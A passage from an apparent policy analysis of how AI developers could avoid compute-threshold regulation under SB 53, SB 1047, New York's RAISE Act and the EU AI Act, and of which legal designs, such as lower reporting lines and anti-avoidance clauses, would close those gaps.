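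Several American states also use revenue, but only to narrow the group of developers that a compute threshold has already selected. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", meaning a developer above the compute threshold that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York adopted the same figure when it aligned its RAISE Act with California's law. A company with $50 billion in revenue but no model above 10^26 operations is outside these laws altogether.

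The revenue condition also leaves out well-funded newcomers. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling a product. Such a company could train a model above 10^26 operations and owe only the lighter duties. It would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Those summaries are the state's most likely way of learning about an unreleased teacher model. Even a company whose revenue grows quickly would not owe the fuller duties until the next calendar year, because the condition is based on the previous year's revenue.

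SB 53 deals with simple cases of splitting a company into affiliates by adding up the revenues of companies under common control. But a large technology company that finances a laboratory through a minority stake, without controlling it, is not an affiliate, however much of the laboratory's computing it supplies. A spending trigger would face a similar problem. The laboratory could receive chips as an investment, leave the expensive experiments to a partner and license the results, or classify research staff as product staff. Accountants and tax authorities have long experience with arrangements like these, so the problem is more familiar than counting operations, but it is not easy.

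### Cost conditions and lower thresholds

A legislature can combine a compute threshold with a second condition. If a model has to meet both, the second condition protects small developers but creates more ways to avoid the rule. If meeting either is enough, the rule covers more models and is harder to avoid. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with the number of users, to catch the most widely used models. They also cite an early draft of a Chinese AI law that uses compute as one of several criteria for identifying "critical AI".

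California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first text of New York's RAISE Act both required more than $100 million of compute as well as 10^26 operations. The cost condition was meant to keep the law from spreading to smaller companies as computing became cheaper, by automatically raising the number of operations needed to meet it. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million. If computing per dollar improves by a factor of 1.3 each year, $100 million would buy about 3.3 × 10^26 operations after five years.

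| Time | Operations for $100 million | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.9 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| After two years | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| After three years | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |

After about two years, the developer in the running example could carry out its full 1.5T run without having any obligations under such a law. SB 1047 would also have adjusted its $100 million threshold for inflation, which would have brought that date forward slightly.

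Cost is easier to manipulate than the number of operations. SB 1047 valued compute at average market prices for cloud services when training began, so a developer could not lower its figure through a partner's discount or the low running costs of its own chips. But the developer made the assessment, which only had to be reasonable. Two honest companies could easily choose prices of $2 and $1.75 per GPU-hour. A run of 10^26 operations that costs $112 million at the first price costs $98 million at the second, which is below the bill's $100 million threshold.

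The first version of the RAISE Act also exempted accredited universities doing academic research, but a buyer that acquired all the rights in a model would have taken on its developer's duties. This would have stopped a company from avoiding the law by having a university train a model and then buying it outright. A company that bought only a licence might still have been outside the law.

A lower threshold with light duties works in the opposite way. Suppose the law required any developer above 0.1T to report its compute count, the models it had built on or learned from, and a few test results, and kept the full duties for models above T. The regulator would then have a record of all the main cases. The parts behind a router have 0.5T each, the base model and the distilled student have 0.9T, and even the 0.29T addition is large enough to report by itself. To hide a 1.5T project by splitting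 it, a developer would need more than fifteen parts, each probably too weak to be worth combining.

The EU is close to having such a rule. Without any change in the law, the AI Office could request technical documentation from every provider it knows of with a model trained on between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, apart from exempt open-source providers. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024, and there are surely more providers than that in this range now. Efficient small runs will keep needing less compute, so the lower threshold would have to fall over time too.

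Light duties also give developers less reason to avoid the lower line. A developer will not give up much capability to escape a short form. If the upper line came with an exemption, a developer might try harder to qualify for it, for example by publishing weights under an open licence or moving the project to a university. Exemptions that depend on the kind of developer therefore fit better on the lower line, where the duties are light, than on the upper one.

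### Rules against avoidance itself

A legislature can write a clause that covers avoidance in general, so that it doesn't have to guess which routes developers will use. American merger law has such a clause. Companies must notify the government of mergers above certain sizes and wait before completing them. Under 16 CFR 801.90, the authorities disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" this obligation and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

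In one of the rule's examples, two companies want to form a large joint venture. One sets up a shell with $3,000 in assets and sells half of its shares to the other for $1,500. Both then put in tens of millions of dollars. Each step looks exempt by itself, but the rule treats the steps together as the formation of one large venture.

The authorities do use this rule. In 2016 Canon agreed to buy Toshiba's medical business for about $6.1 billion, and Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended. A shell company bought the voting shares for less than $1,000, while Canon paid almost the entire price for options on those shares and a single non-voting share. Canon exercised the options after the merger authorities approved the deal. The companies had a commercial reason to hurry, but the structure served only to get the money to Toshiba before the waiting period ended. In 2019 each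 company agreed to pay the United States $2.5 million.

European authorities reached a similar result without such a clause. The Commission fined Canon €28 million because it treated the temporary sale and the final one as parts of a single merger. It did not have to find that Canon meant to avoid anything.

The EU Court of Justice took the same approach to environmental law in case C-392/96, *Commission v Ireland* (1999). An EU directive required an assessment of projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. Ireland had exempted peat extraction on less than 50 hectares, among other projects, and had not prevented developers from splitting projects to stay under the limits. The Commission pointed out that no peat extraction had ever undergone an assessment, although industrial methods were destroying the bogs. The Court held that developers must not be able to avoid assessment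 by splitting projects that together are likely to have significant effects.

The judgment was against a member state for writing its thresholds badly, so it does not directly oblige anyone to add up training runs. It is still a more useful drafting template than the American rule because it depends on combined effects and leaves motive out. An AI equivalent could add together the compute of all models that a developer trains under one plan and offers as one service. The three 0.5T models behind a router would then count as 1.5T. Developers would respond by selling the models separately and leaving customers to combine them, which would at least be less convenient.

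In EU law, the general doctrine on abuse of rights might also apply to a training plan designed to stay under a compute threshold. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company collected subsidies for exporting potato starch to Switzerland and had the goods driven straight back to Germany. The Court held that abuse requires two things: the formal conditions of the rules are met without achieving their purpose, and the company created those conditions artificially to obtain the advantage. The Court applied the doctrine to value-added tax in *Halifax* (2006), and later cases confirmed that it applies even if no written rule provides for it.

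This doctrine would cover the chain of five 30% additions if one company had set up the others only to keep each addition small and avoid a provider's duties. The firms would then be independent only on paper. The developer that caps its run at 0.95T has a much stronger case. Its model is weaker, so the arrangement is not artificial, and in *Halifax* the Court accepted that businesses may choose the structure that limits their tax. Distillation would usually be acceptable too, because it produces a cheaper model that customers want. Publishing synthetic data only to take it out of the count falls somewhere between these cases.

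It is also uncertain whether avoiding a duty is an "advantage" that the doctrine covers. The leading cases concern subsidies, tax deductions and exemptions that somebody claimed, whereas a developer below 10^25 FLOP makes no such claim. Under *Halifax*, a finding of abuse cannot lead to a penalty without a clear and unambiguous legal basis, so the Commission could perhaps treat the model as if it were above the threshold, but it could hardly fine the developer for failing to notify. Since the Commission can already designate a model without proving motive, the doctrine would add little except for arrangements whose parts are each too weak to designate.

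An explicit anti-avoidance clause would supply the legal basis but make developers' duties less certain. A developer has to decide before a large run begins whether to notify, and a fixed threshold lets it do so with a calculation. Under a test of purpose, two developers with identical 0.95T models could have different duties because one had received a legal memo. A cautious company would notify in both cases, or drop an efficiency improvement that happened to bring a run under the threshold, while a less scrupulous one would ask its engineers to write down a technical reason for staying under it.

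American merger officials ease this problem by giving companies informal advice before they file. The AI Office could do the same for training plans, but developers would have to reveal those plans to get an answer, and some stay below the threshold partly to avoid revealing them.

### Which design covers which route

The table assumes that the records are accurate, and that the lower line is 0.1T.

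| Route | Designation | Capability test | Company spending | Lower line, light duties | Anti-avoidance clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 0.5T models behind a router | only if one model qualifies alone | if testers test the whole system | if the company is large | yes | yes, if the aim was to split the count |
| 0.9T base with 0.29T added by another company | if the second company counts as a provider | if someone tests the new version | rarely | yes | only if the companies coordinated |
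| 0.9T student of an unreleased 10T teacher | if capable or widely used | yes | usually, because of the teacher's cost | yes | doubtful |
| Planned 1.5T run capped at 0.95T | if capable or widely used | if above the level set | if the company is large | yes | only with proof of purpose |
| Efficient small run | if capable or widely used | yes | if the company is large | until runs shrink below 0.1T | no |

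The lower line has the most entries without a condition, but it gives the regulator only information. The regulator still needs a designation power or a capability test to impose the full duties on a model that turns up there. In the EU, designation could follow directly from the documents that the AI Office can already request. The American state laws give regulators no comparable power to bring in a single model below 10^26 operations, so even a regulator that knew about a distilled student model would have to wait for the legislature to act.
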